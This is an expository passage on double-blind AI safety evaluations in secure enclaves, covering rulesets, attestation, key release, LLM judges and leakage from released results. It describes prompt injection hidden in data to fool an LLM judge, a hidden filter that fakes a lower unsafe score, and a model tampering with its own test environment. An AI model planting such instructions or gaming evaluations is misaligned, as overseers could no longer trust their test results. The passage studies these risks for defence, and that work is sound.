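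In the running example, A is again the model owner and B is the evaluator. A allows only itself to read the weights, and B allows only itself to read the prompts. The answers carry both restrictions, and since $\{A\} \cap \{B\} = \emptyset$, nobody may read them. The test can still run because Myers and Liskov let a program compute with data that nobody may read, as long as it doesn't send the data anywhere the label forbids. The enclave can generate and score 1,000 answers that no person sees. The score starts with the same restrictions. A then adds B as a reader of the score, and B adds A, so both may read the score, but still nobody may read the answers.

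Labels must also track indirect copying. Suppose a program sets $x$ to 0, then changes it to 1 if a secret bit $b$ is 1. Then $x$ equals $b$, although the program never copied $b$ directly. Software monitoring the program could stop it just before it sets $x$ to 1, but stopping would reveal that $b$ is 1. The database auditor's refusal gave away three numbers in the same way. Myers and Liskov avoid this problem by checking most of the code before it runs. A failed check then reveals nothing about the secret data, because the program hasn't read it yet.

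The model's labels control who may read something but not how much or how often. One example is a program that checks whether a password is correct. Each yes or no answer reveals a little about the password file, and someone who tried enough passwords could eventually work out the contents. The file's owner has to judge whether a single answer reveals little enough to release. The model also doesn't cover leaks through timing, such as a program that runs more slowly when a secret bit is 1.

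### A ruleset for the running example

A ruleset for the 70-billion-parameter model and the 1,000 secret prompts could look like this:

| Rule | Type | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| The code may use only the weights file and the prompt file whose fingerprints both sides have recorded. | Input | Both together |
| Only the exact code that both sides have signed may run. | Runtime | Both together |
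| The test may run once, within 14 days of the second signature. | Runtime | Both together |
| The evaluator may not receive the weights, the activations or the model's answers. | Output | Owner |
| The owner may not receive the prompts or the model's answers. | Output | Evaluator |
| Both sides receive the percentage of unsafe answers, rounded to a whole number. | Output | Both together |
| The enclave erases everything else when it shuts down. | Output | Both together |
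| A request without a reply after ten days counts as refused. | Governance | Both together |

The last column applies Myers and Liskov's principle. The owner can decide alone to let the evaluator see activations, because the rule restricting them protects only the owner. It can't do the same for the model's answers if the evaluator's rules also restrict them. Both sides rely on the rule about who receives the score, so neither can change it alone.

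Making a rule stricter needs more care than it does in the label model. The owner can already refuse future requests, so adding a prohibition that applies only to them gives it no extra power. But if it could add a prohibition during a run, it might block a score it guessed would be bad. The ruleset for each request should therefore freeze at the second signature, and new rules should apply only to later requests.

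Software can enforce most of the rules in this table, since a computer can compare fingerprints, count runs and round a percentage. But software can't stop the evaluator from telling a journalist the score, so an owner who wants time to fix a problem before publication needs a contract.

### When the rules block every run

Suppose the owner adds a rule that its staff must read every answer before any result leaves the enclave, in case the model has repeated a trade secret, such as confidential instructions from the owner. The evaluator's rules forbid this because answers reveal prompts. If the model replies that it won't explain how to store a nerve agent, the owner can easily guess the question.

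No request can now satisfy both sides. A request that lets the owner's staff read the answers breaks the evaluator's rule, and any other request breaks the owner's. The test is deadlocked even though the software is working correctly. The parties can discover this before they upload anything, because the conflict is in the rules themselves.

The test can't run until one side relaxes its rule. The owner could insist on reading the answers only when a request would release text. The test in the table could then run, and the owner would give up almost nothing. A whole-number percentage has 101 possible values, less than seven bits of information, which is too little to contain a trade secret of any length.

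The deadlock returns if the evaluator wants to see what the model wrote. With a score of 38%, there are 380 unsafe answers to read. The two could agree that the owner will check only 20 of them, chosen at random. The evaluator would then have to replace the 20 prompts behind those answers, and the owner would be taking a risk on the 360 it hadn't checked.

They could also have a program check all 380 answers inside the enclave and tell the owner only whether it found a trade secret. An ordinary program can search for exact phrases from a list. A language model could help if an answer describes a secret training method in different words, because recognising it then requires understanding the text.

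### Why no program can check every program

The owner and the evaluator cannot have a program that reads any request and always decides correctly whether it obeys the rules. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't.

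No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it obeys a rule such as "never send a prompt to the owner". For any program $P$ that doesn't use the prompts, we could write a new program that runs $P$ and then sends the first prompt to the owner. The new program breaks the rule exactly when $P$ finishes. If a checker always gave the right verdict on the rule, we could use it to find out whether $P$ finishes or runs forever. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it.

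Trying every possible input is impractical, although it is possible in principle because real computations have time limits. A prompt file of 16 million bits has roughly $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions. Myers and Liskov call it clearly infeasible to evaluate every path through a program.

Rice's theorem still allows checkers that sometimes reject harmless programs. Myers and Liskov's compile-time check is one of these, because it accepts only code that it can prove safe under the labels. For example, a program with the instruction "if 2 is greater than 3, send the prompts to the owner" would never leak anything, but a simple checker would find a path from the prompts to the owner and reject it. The programmer then has to rewrite the code in a form that the checker can prove safe.

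Designers can also restrict what programmers may write. Spacelift's customers write their policies in Rego, a language deliberately made less powerful than a general programming language so that every policy finishes running. Such a language suits rules, but evaluation code has to run an entire language model. An enclave can instead use an allow-list to restrict which operations that code may call.

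If the enclave can release only a whole-number percentage, each run reveals less than seven bits, whatever the code does inside. This limit holds even if every reviewer missed a malicious line, but it rules out requests for longer results. Most systems also rely on people to read the code, because none of these methods can verify that a test measures what it is meant to measure.

### Approving each request or a class of requests

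Approving every request separately is slow. In the 2024 trial, creating and approving one computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent moving the assets, running the code and returning the result. At that rate, 50 requests would need more than 22 hours of joint meetings. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues conclude that future research must find ways to avoid the roughly 30-minute approval process. In OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, the parties can consent either by manual review or automatically.

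The parties could approve a class of requests in advance, as long as software can recognise its members. A workable class fixes the code and lets only a few details vary. For example, the parties might approve any request that runs the signed scoring program on the signed prompts with a new version of the model, returns one whole-number percentage, and keeps the total to at most 12 runs a year. Software can check each of these conditions without analysing the scoring program. The class "any request that reveals nothing sensitive" wouldn't work, because Rice's theorem rules out a general check for that property.

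Approving a class also increases the damage a mistake can do. If both reviewers miss a harmful line in the scoring program, that line runs up to 12 times. Separate approvals would give them 12 chances to notice it, although few people will read the same program as carefully the twelfth time. It therefore makes sense to spend some of the time saved on a much more thorough first review.

Requests that are harmless on their own can also be revealing when combined. If the class let the owner choose which prompts to include, the owner could run the test on all 1,000 prompts and then on 999, and work out the result for the omitted prompt from the difference between the two precise scores. This is why the example fixes the prompt file and limits the number of runs.

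Permitting a broader class of questions would save more time. For example, the parties might want to permit any question about how the model handles requests for weapons, including questions nobody has written yet. But somebody would have to decide whether each new question fits that description.

### A language model as the trusted third party

In an escrow arrangement, an organisation that both sides trust handles the secret material. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose giving this job to a language model. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, what they may put in and what the model may output. The model must keep no memory of previous runs, and each party must be able to verify that the agreed model and prompt are in use.

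Their simplest example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Each enters a number, and the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second". Cryptography already solves this efficiently. A model is more useful for questions that are hard to express as a formula, such as whether a company stores customer data unsafely. The company and its regulator would agree on a prompt, and the model would examine the company's code and database but could output only "YES" or "NO".

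The guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a model will interpret an English instruction correctly, because English is imprecise. They asked Gemini-1.5-Flash to check solutions to 1,000 randomly generated puzzles in which connected points on a diagram must have different colours. It judged only 35% of the solutions correctly, which is worse than random guessing, but did better at writing code to check them. The model dates from 2024 and much stronger ones now exist, so the result is a poor guide to current models. It does suggest using ordinary code wherever the question has an exact answer.

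A model in an enclave can still repeat secrets in its output. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system that tries to prevent this. They train the model to resist questions designed to make it repeat private text word for word, and a second component rewrites any output that still seems to contain sensitive information. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on other tasks. A joint evaluation could use something similar to remove trade secrets from the 380 answers. But evaluators who want to know exactly what a model wrote may object to reading a paraphrase, especially if the software rewrites the unsafe details.

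### The auditor-in-a-box prototype

*Auditor in a box*, a 2026 prototype, uses a model as judge and requires approval from both parties. The two parties write a plan that sets out the inputs, each step of the computation and the permitted outputs. A step can be Python code or an instruction to a named open language model. Both parties sign the plan, then send their encrypted data to an enclave, which runs the plan.

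The parties can use the plan to approve a class of questions in advance. In the demonstration, a user uploads her chat messages, and a fictional AI company may ask what percentage of her conversations are about work and what percentage are personal. A model checks whether the question fits the agreed scope and, if it does, classifies the conversations. A filter then looks for personal details and enforces a minimum group size of three, and a final check compares the output with the agreed policy. The company receives only the totals. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a related workshop paper, specifies that questions outside the scope never run and that any change of scope needs new signatures from both parties.

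*Auditor in a box* suggests that a developer keep its logs encrypted, with only an enclave holding the key. The developer could then search the logs for misuse within the agreed scope but couldn't browse them. This could help with the dispute over data retention that led ARC Prize to decline to run its verified tests on one Anthropic model. But the developer's servers would normally still handle the test questions in plain text before encrypting them. A test owner would have to trust the developer not to keep another copy, unless the model under test also ran in an enclave.

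The judging model will sometimes be wrong, so the prototype includes appeals. Suppose the model flags a conversation because it mistakes an internal product name for the name of a public figure. The flagged party can request a second question that would settle the matter, or submit a small correction to the data, such as fixing a misspelling. The enclave evaluates the appeal under instructions both parties have signed.

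A dishonest party could keep appealing with different attempts until something gets past the judge. The design therefore includes a public ledger that the enclave can add to but nobody can delete from. It lists rejections, appeals and their outcomes, with a few words about each successful correction. An honest party would leave an occasional correction, while someone testing the judge for weaknesses would leave a long trail of rejections. The ledger doesn't contain the questions or the data, but as with database refusals, a pattern of rejections might still reveal something about them.

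*Auditor in a box* claims that this process can settle basically any dispute, because a party that the model has wrongly flagged will always have evidence to clear itself. That seems too optimistic, since the evidence may be a trade secret or lie outside the data in the enclave. The parties also supply their own data, so a dishonest one could submit a false correction or leave out incriminating files. The proposal partly addresses this risk of dishonesty by having a human auditor with wide access to the developer return periodically to check that the system is still connected to the real data and to look for new questions to ask.

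Because the judge is an open model, either party can download it and practise attacking it in private. For example, a party could hide an instruction in its data that tells the judge to approve everything, and refine the wording until it works. One suggested defence is to choose the judge at random from several models when the plan runs. If an attack fools two out of five models, it succeeds 40% of the time. Each side could also add its own secret filter to detect such attacks, provided the filter can only read the data and return very little.

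The prototype runs complete examples in a real enclave, but *Auditor in a box* describes it as unfinished. Its security depends on the hardware and on the model's judgement, and even a capable model may lack the information to answer a question. The interface isn't ready for real users, and a restart may erase their plans and data. No motivated attacker has seriously tried to break its guarantees. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see each side's data, so for now one person could supply both signatures.

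## How a secure enclave holds both parties to what they approved

After the owner and the evaluator sign a ruleset and a piece of code, the test has to run on a computer, which often belongs to a cloud company. Whoever controls that computer could load different software, copy the weights or invent a score. A secure enclave lets each party check what the computer is running before sending it anything secret.

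### What the chip measures and signs

An enclave is a feature of some server processors. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret numbers, from which the chip derives a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

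Encryption wouldn't help if the software inside the enclave sent the prompts to the owner, so the parties also need to know which software is running. They check this with hashes, the digital fingerprints that the example ruleset already uses for the weights file. Trask and colleagues describe how each layer of software hashes the next as the machine starts. The processor hashes the firmware, which is the first code to run. The firmware hashes the core of the operating system before handing over control, and so on up to the evaluation program itself. An altered operating system can't prevent the change from being detected, because the firmware recorded its hash before it ran.

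The chip puts the hashes in a signed report, called the attestation. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started, and each party uses that key to set up a connection that only this enclave can read. Without this key, an attacker could show the evaluator a genuine report from one machine and collect the prompts on another. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research suggesting that an attacker can still silently divert such a connection to a compromised machine.

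The hashes describe what the machine loaded when it started, so they may not reflect later changes. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that a host can add memory to a running enclave and that the enclave's report doesn't cover the contents of that memory. The measured software therefore has to check everything it loads later. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt immediately if a model under test tampered with its own weights or test environment, because the hash would no longer match. For that to work, something would have to keep measuring them throughout the run.

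Large models run on graphics processors, which are separate chips that need their own protection. NVIDIA's H100 can isolate its memory and produce its own attestation, and the main processor encrypts whatever it sends to the H100. But an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 140-gigabyte model in the running example needs at least two, with protected links between them. Trask and colleagues used one H100 in their 2026 trial and list clusters of many machines as a next step.

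### How each party checks the report and releases its keys

Each party checks the report itself, so neither has to take the other's word. It verifies that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the hashes match the ones it expects. It also sends the enclave a random number that the signed report must include, which shows that the report is fresh. Otherwise, a host could save a report on the approved software, load different software, and send the old report.

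If every hash matches, the party releases its asset, though in practice it may only need to release a key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how this works for weights. The owner encrypts the 140-gigabyte file and can then keep it in ordinary cloud storage. A key-management service holds the decryption key. The enclave sends its attestation to the service, which checks it and returns the key in a form that only this enclave can open. The evaluator can protect its prompts in the same way.

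Who runs the key service affects who could obtain the key. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but a thief who takes over the owner's administrator account could rewrite the release policy and collect the key, and so could the cloud company. An owner that runs the service on its own machine avoids these risks, but building it securely and getting the attestation checks right is difficult. The service can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a RAND report on protecting model weights effectively requires this for models that state-backed thieves might target.

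Under a mutual veto, each party has a good reason to control its own key. If the owner withholds its key, the test can't run, even if a bug in the approval software counts the owner's refusal as a yes. But the owner can't take a key back once an enclave has it. The owner also has to keep its list of acceptable hashes up to date. If the parties find a flaw in one version of the enclave software but its hash stays on the list, an attacker can start that version, present a valid attestation, and receive the key.

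Both parties must still approve the code before it runs. With PySyft, which both double-blind trials used, the parties first upload their code and assets to the enclave, then review each other's code.

The secrets are already inside the enclave when the parties decide whether to approve code, so the software also has to limit what approved code can do. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, PySyft versions up to 0.9.5 ran approved code without checking it for dangerous operations or isolating it properly. If a reviewer missed a harmful line, its author could take over the whole server. The 2026 trial used a later version.

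### Why both parties should be able to rebuild the software

A matching hash shows that the enclave is running a particular file, but not what the file does. People review source code, the text that programmers write, but the enclave often runs a compiled version, and the chip hashes that version. If the owner compiles the source code that the evaluator has read and sends the evaluator the resulting hash, the evaluator still has to trust that the owner didn't add a line before compiling.

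To check the file, the evaluator can compile the same source code and compare hashes. But the hashes often differ for harmless reasons, such as a compiler that writes the current time into the file, and the evaluator can't tell these differences from malicious ones. A reproducible build removes them, so the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. The evaluator can also rely on an auditor it trusts to do the check, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted file.

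Every step of the build has to be reproducible, including the final packaging. If it can't be, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using tools that compare the compiled file with the source code, or having a third party build and vouch for the software. They also recommend keeping the software small, because each external library is another place for an attacker to hide something.

Nobody outside the chip company can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, because their source code is secret. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one evaluator. That is a fair argument about targeted attacks, but it doesn't address a firmware flaw that affects everyone. A party can at least refuse versions with known problems.

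Cloud companies also add their own code. In *SoK*, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) found that the major cloud providers' enclave services all leave the provider in control of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust. Some providers also intervene in the attestation process. ANSSI likewise concludes that customers of current cloud services can't verify every step of a protected virtual machine's startup, often because the provider won't let them review the first code that runs.

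### Approving code that one party cannot read

So far, both parties have been able to read all the code except the chip's firmware. But the owner's inference code, which runs the weights, may reveal how the model works, and the evaluator's scoring code may reveal what it is looking for.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design partly avoids this problem by keeping secrets out of the program. The enclave runs a generic loader that anyone can inspect, and the owner sends the model's design and weights as encrypted data. This should work well for a model built from standard parts, but less well for one that needs unusual code.

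In the more commercial approach of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties agree on signed software, permitted network connections, rules for logging and conditions for releasing keys, but they don't necessarily read each other's code. NVIDIA acknowledges that code handling sensitive data may still need a source review or an outside audit.

Trask and colleagues propose redacting the secret portions. They note that any program can be broken down into operations too simple to be secret. A model's inference code might multiply two tables of numbers, add a third and keep the largest values. Each of these operations is available in public libraries such as PyTorch, and only their arrangement is secret. None of them can send anything over a network, so hidden code that uses only such operations can't send the prompts anywhere.

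A tool called syft-restrict applies this idea. The evaluator sees the owner's code with the secret parts blacked out, along with an attestation that those parts call only operations on an agreed allow-list. The evaluator can redact its scoring code in the same way, but the allow-list for that code must also exclude operations that could expose the owner's design.

This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, which rules out a general check on what programs do. The tool only has to check the code's text for the operations it calls. It has to reject some harmless programs, such as those that choose an operation by name while running.

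*In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* proposes checking a program against a privacy policy inside the enclave, so the data's owner never sees the code. Akkus and Rimac (2026), in *CACTEE*, use an enclave running public software to examine a secret dataset, model or program and sign a certificate of the results. For example, the enclave could compile the owner's secret source code and certify that a particular file came from a known build process. The evaluator would then not have to trust the owner's claim about where the hash came from.

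### Hidden code can still give a false score

The allow-list prevents direct transmission as long as every operation on it is safe. A single unsafe one could defeat it. For example, an operation that opens a saved file and runs any instructions inside it would let the hidden code do almost anything. AI libraries contain a great many operations, so somebody has to check the list carefully, but the parties can reuse it for later tests.

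The argument doesn't show that the code computes what its author says it does. Multiplication, addition and comparison are enough to build a language model, so they are also enough to build a small filter that recognises questions about weapons. The owner could hide such a filter in the redacted code and have it replace the model's answers with polite refusals. The evaluator would then receive a score of 5% unsafe answers when the true figure was 38%, even though every hash and signature was correct and the weights were genuine. The evaluator could also cheat by hiding scoring code that counts refusals as unsafe.

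Hidden code could also encode secrets in the results that the ruleset allows out, and only limits on those results can address that.

If the model is already on sale, the evaluator could check for a hidden filter by revealing some of its prompts. After the run, the enclave would pick 50 prompts at random and release the model's answers to them. The evaluator would then send the same 50 prompts to the public version of the model and compare the two sets of answers. To lower the score from 38% to 5%, the filter would have to change 330 of the 1,000 answers, and a random sample of 50 would almost certainly include some of them. If the filter changed only 20 answers, the sample would miss all of them about 36% of the time.

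The ruleset would have to permit this check, and the evaluator would need to replace the 50 prompts. The evaluator would also need to interpret any differences carefully, because models often answer the same question differently each time and the public version may have extra safeguards. Before release there is no public version to compare with, so the evaluator would need to see more of the code or wait for the release.

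### Who both parties still have to trust

An enclave replaces trust in the other party with trust in several companies and services:

| Who | What the parties rely on them to do | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Keep signing keys secret and supply sound firmware | Someone forges a report for any software they like |
| Cloud company | Guard the machines and not collude with a chip maker | Its staff read the weights and prompts |
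| Attestation verifier | Check reports correctly | A party sends its asset to the wrong software |
| Key service | Release keys only to approved software | A thief decrypts the asset |
| Host | Keep the enclave switched on | The test never finishes |

According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud company could defeat the system only by colluding with the hardware manufacturer. The guarantee therefore holds only if the parties believe the two companies have too little incentive to collude. That is easiest to believe when neither company has a stake in the test. But some AI developers, such as Google, also run large cloud services, so the evaluator may have to trust the model's owner as the cloud provider.

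A party can verify attestations itself, but Eisoldt and colleagues found that most cloud services require customers to rely on the provider for this. The same company may then both supply the machine and verify its attestations. The 2026 trial with a Google model had this weakness, and it also used some software that outsiders could not inspect or rebuild.

The host is whoever launches the enclave. In Trask and colleagues' design, the host's only special privilege is the ability to switch the enclave off. NVIDIA adds that whoever operates the machine can also block its network connection or refuse to start it. None of these actions exposes the weights or the prompts, and the other party will notice that the run has stopped.

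NVIDIA also lists problems that its protections don't cover, including flaws in the code inside the enclave, programs that log the prompts they receive, and dishonest administrators of the key service. Any of these can occur even when the attestation is correct, so the parties still have to review the software and decide who may administer the keys.

### What attacks on the hardware have shown

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated attestation on current Intel and AMD processors, and SecurityWeek reported that one of their attacks also broke attestation for NVIDIA's graphics processors. Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company therefore plans no mitigations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes the attacks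 largely to the way the processors encrypt memory, which manufacturers can fix only by changing the hardware. Until they do, security depends heavily on whoever controls physical access to the servers.

Guards don't help against an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describe separate ways to undermine attestation on AMD server chips without physical access.

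ANSSI considers the technology a useful extra layer of defence, but not secure enough against a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It notes that researchers have regularly bypassed the protections since they appeared about ten years ago. It advises anyone who distrusts a cloud provider to find another or use dedicated machines in a place they control.

Two organisations running a joint evaluation can't both follow the advice to use their own machines, because only one of them can control the building where the enclave runs. If the model's owner hosts the enclave, the weights are at no extra risk, but the owner could attack the hardware to read the evaluator's prompts. If the evaluator hosts it, the weights are exposed instead. A cloud company with no stake in the result is probably the best compromise, especially if both parties can inspect its physical security.

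How much ANSSI's warning matters also depends on what the parties fear. An enclave gives a great deal of protection to an evaluator that mainly worries about its prompts ending up in a log file, because breaking open a server has to be deliberate. It gives much less protection to an owner whose weights might interest a foreign intelligence service.

### When neither side accepts the other's hardware

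Rival governments might not trust any chip that the other side could have tampered with. Several proposals address this problem, mostly for verifying international agreements on AI.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a system in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. Simple devices copy and hash the network traffic of the operator's AI servers, and the other side, the verifier, receives only the hashes. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the original records into a sealed computing environment. Machines there check the records against the hashes and rerun the work. Because each side trusts only chips made in its own country, machines from different sources repeat the calculation and compare results. Inspectors check the wiring, and guards watch who enters.

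Random challenges work because the operator has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick. If a fraction $f$ of the records are false and the verifier checks $n$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With 1% of the records false, 300 checks catch the cheat about 95% of the time. To deter cheating, the chance of detection multiplied by what the cheat would lose if caught only has to exceed what the cheat would gain. Cankaya notes that hardware faults also cause mismatches, so the two sides need an agreed procedure for telling a fault from a fraud. Otherwise a cheat could dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction.

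A regulator could use such records to check that the model an owner sells is the same one it submitted for testing. An enclave used only during the test can't establish this.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified and that runs computations without exposing either side's secrets. They also propose adding purpose-built verification devices to other data centres, and think the whole scheme is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

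*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting the checks next to each AI chip. A small processor with a public design would share a sealed enclosure with the chip and monitor all data going into or out of the chip. Tampering with the enclosure would erase its secret keys. Several states could jointly control the rules the processor enforces, so that certain large computations would need every state's approval, giving each state a veto.

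These proposals differ mainly on whether rivals can ever trust the same chip. The sealed-enclosure proposal depends on a public design and a closely monitored supply chain. Cankaya argues that nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced chip is free of tampering, and that new hardware would take years, so he relies on existing equipment and repeated calculations. His plan needs more guards and inspectors. None of these systems fully exists yet, and an ordinary joint evaluation alone is unlikely to justify building one.

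### What cryptography costs instead

Cryptography can remove the need for trusted chips. In multi-party computation, each party splits its secret into pieces that look random on their own, and the parties' computers exchange messages to calculate with the pieces. Neither party sees the other's secret. Each party also has a veto, because the calculation stops if its computer stops replying.

Cryptography is much slower than an enclave. Trask and colleagues put an enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, citing a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which sells the chips. At the speeds that Rajore and colleagues measured in 2024, 1,000 prompts would take about 3 hours and 25 minutes with cryptography, compared with 54 seconds on protected hardware, and their model was a tenth the size of the one in the running example. An evaluator could accept that delay for a short test that runs once a year, but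 probably not for long written answers from a much larger model. In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that homomorphic encryption, a related method that calculates directly on encrypted data, was not yet mature enough to run AI models at the scale and speed required.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the owner prove that it ran a particular model correctly without revealing the weights. This could expose the hidden filter, because the proof would fail if the answers didn't come from the agreed calculation. But the owner has to run the model on the prompts to produce the proof, so the owner sees the prompts and the test isn't double-blind. Cankaya lists these proofs as a fallback for checking records, to adopt if they mature.

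## What approved results can still reveal

An enclave keeps the weights and prompts inside, but it has to release results for the test to be worth running. Reviewers usually approve those results one request at a time, but a few hundred individually harmless scores may together reveal an entire answer key.

Enclave software often controls who receives a result without limiting what the result contains. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a system for two parties who distrust each other. Both can see which components can send data out and who may receive it. The system doesn't filter that data, and the paper leaves output filters to future work.

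### How many bits a result can carry

A result with $N$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information. A count of passes out of 1,000 can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits. The weights in the running example are 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits. An egress limit, which caps what may leave the enclave, makes use of this difference in size:

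| What leaves the enclave in each run | Most bits it can carry | Runs needed to carry out all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A whole-number percentage | 6.7 | 168 billion |
| A count of passes | 10 | 112 billion |
| A pass or fail for each prompt | 1,000 | 1.12 billion |
| 1,000 full answers of 300 words | 16 million | 70,000 |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which hidden code turns every result into a piece of the weights and no reviewer ever notices. Even then, a thief who received one count a day would need about 300 million years to collect them all. Models usually keep most of their ability when each weight is stored in 4 bits, which would cut the time to about 75 million years. AI developers also protect their own servers by limiting how fast data can leave. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun doing this on the systems that hold its weights.

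Releasing a model's full answers can reveal much more, but evaluators often need them. Trask and colleagues describe how, in the 2026 trial with a Google model, the nonprofit evaluator AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and had its staff judge them. That model was already on sale, so its answers revealed little that a paying customer couldn't get.

A cap on the number of bits released doesn't control what those bits reveal. Suppose a request checks whether the model can continue a passage from a particular novel word for word. If the novel's publisher is suing the model's owner, the single yes or no could be worth millions of dollars. A request that returns a pass or fail for each prompt could run 1,000 such checks at once. Only a reviewer who reads the request and understands why somebody might want the answer can stop such requests.

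### What repeated scores reveal about a test

Suppose the evaluator's test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with a secret answer key. The key is 1,000 bits long and an exact score carries at most 10 bits, so nobody can be sure of recovering the whole key from fewer than 100 scores. In the 1960s, mathematicians studying a coin-weighing puzzle found a method that needs only about 250. Each request would be for one overall score, and a reviewer looking at any one request would see nothing wrong.

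If the ruleset allows new versions of the model, the model owner could, without seeing the questions, submit a program that reads each one inside the enclave and answers according to a plan.

People have done much the same in machine-learning contests, where entrants submit predictions and the organisers return a score. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017), Jacob Whitehill used the scores alone to work out the hidden answers in the first stage of a cancer-screening contest. He got a perfect score and came fourth out of 848 without training a model for the task. The contest reported scores to five decimal places, so each one could reveal more than a simple count.

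Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had already shown in *The Ladder* (2015) that an entrant can climb a leaderboard by guessing at random and combining the guesses that happened to score well. On the 1,000-question test, it can be roughly estimated that 12 runs would raise the score from 50% to about 53%, and 100 runs would raise it to about 60%, without the entrant using any knowledge of the subject.

Repeated testing can distort a score even if nobody cheats. If an owner tests 27 equally good versions of a model, the number Meta tried on Chatbot Arena, and reports only the best score, luck alone could add about three points on a test of this length. The gain would be smaller if the versions tended to fail the same questions.

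### What outputs reveal about a model

The evaluator can also learn about the model from its outputs. In the last step of a language model, a table of weights turns a list of a few thousand numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), recovered this table for two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20 in API fees. They also found the length of the list in GPT-3.5, a figure OpenAI had kept secret. They used only outputs that the API was designed to provide. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them.

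The attack recovered only the last layer. In a 70-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 128,000 word fragments, that layer would hold 1% to 2% of the weights. But a model's dimensions alone may interest a competitor, and they take only a few dozen bits to write down.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites work by Carlini and others on extracting weights and training data as a reason to isolate models in secure hardware. Isolation protects against theft of the model file, but it wouldn't have stopped the attack on OpenAI's models, because the information left in ordinary responses. Restricting the responses would help much more, since an evaluator who receives only a percentage gets very little information to use in an attack.

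### Why approximate answers may not hide the details

An obvious defence is to make the results less exact. *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, 2003) shows how inexact they have to be. In the running example, the secret could be a list of 1,000 bits, each recording whether the model's answer to one prompt was unsafe. Someone may choose any group of prompts and ask how many of the answers to them were unsafe. The system replies with a count that is wrong by at most $E$.

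If that person asks about every possible group, they can recover all but $4E$ of the bits by finding any list that fits every reply to within $E$. At least one such list exists, because the true list fits. The list they find may wrongly mark some safe prompts as unsafe. For the group made up of these prompts, the true count of unsafe prompts is zero, and the count according to their list is the size of the group. Both counts are within $E$ of the same reply, so the group contains at most $2E$ prompts. By the same argument, their list marks at most $2E$ unsafe prompts as safe.

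If the system rounds every count to the nearest ten, $E$ is 5, so at least 980 of the 1,000 entries in the reconstructed list are correct. Nobody could ask about all $2^{1000}$ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also proved that an ordinary computer can recover nearly the whole list from replies about randomly chosen groups if the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of bits. The number of groups it needs grows only slightly faster than $n$. For 1,000 prompts, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 32, so rounding to the nearest ten probably won't protect the list if the other party can choose groups freely and ask tens of thousands of times.

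The parties can prevent this by fixing the group and limiting the number of questions, which the example ruleset does. The remaining risk comes from the few runs they allow.

### What the defences cost in accuracy

Rounding a score to a whole percentage changes it by at most half a point and cuts the information in each score from 10 bits to 6.7. This slows an attacker but doesn't usefully limit what many scores reveal together.

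Random noise can do so, provided that the parties keep track of the total. Cryptographers and statisticians use a definition called differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two versions of the secret list that differ in one entry, and let $M$ be the program that adds the noise. For every set of possible outputs $Y$, the program must satisfy

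$$\Pr[M(x) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in Y]$$

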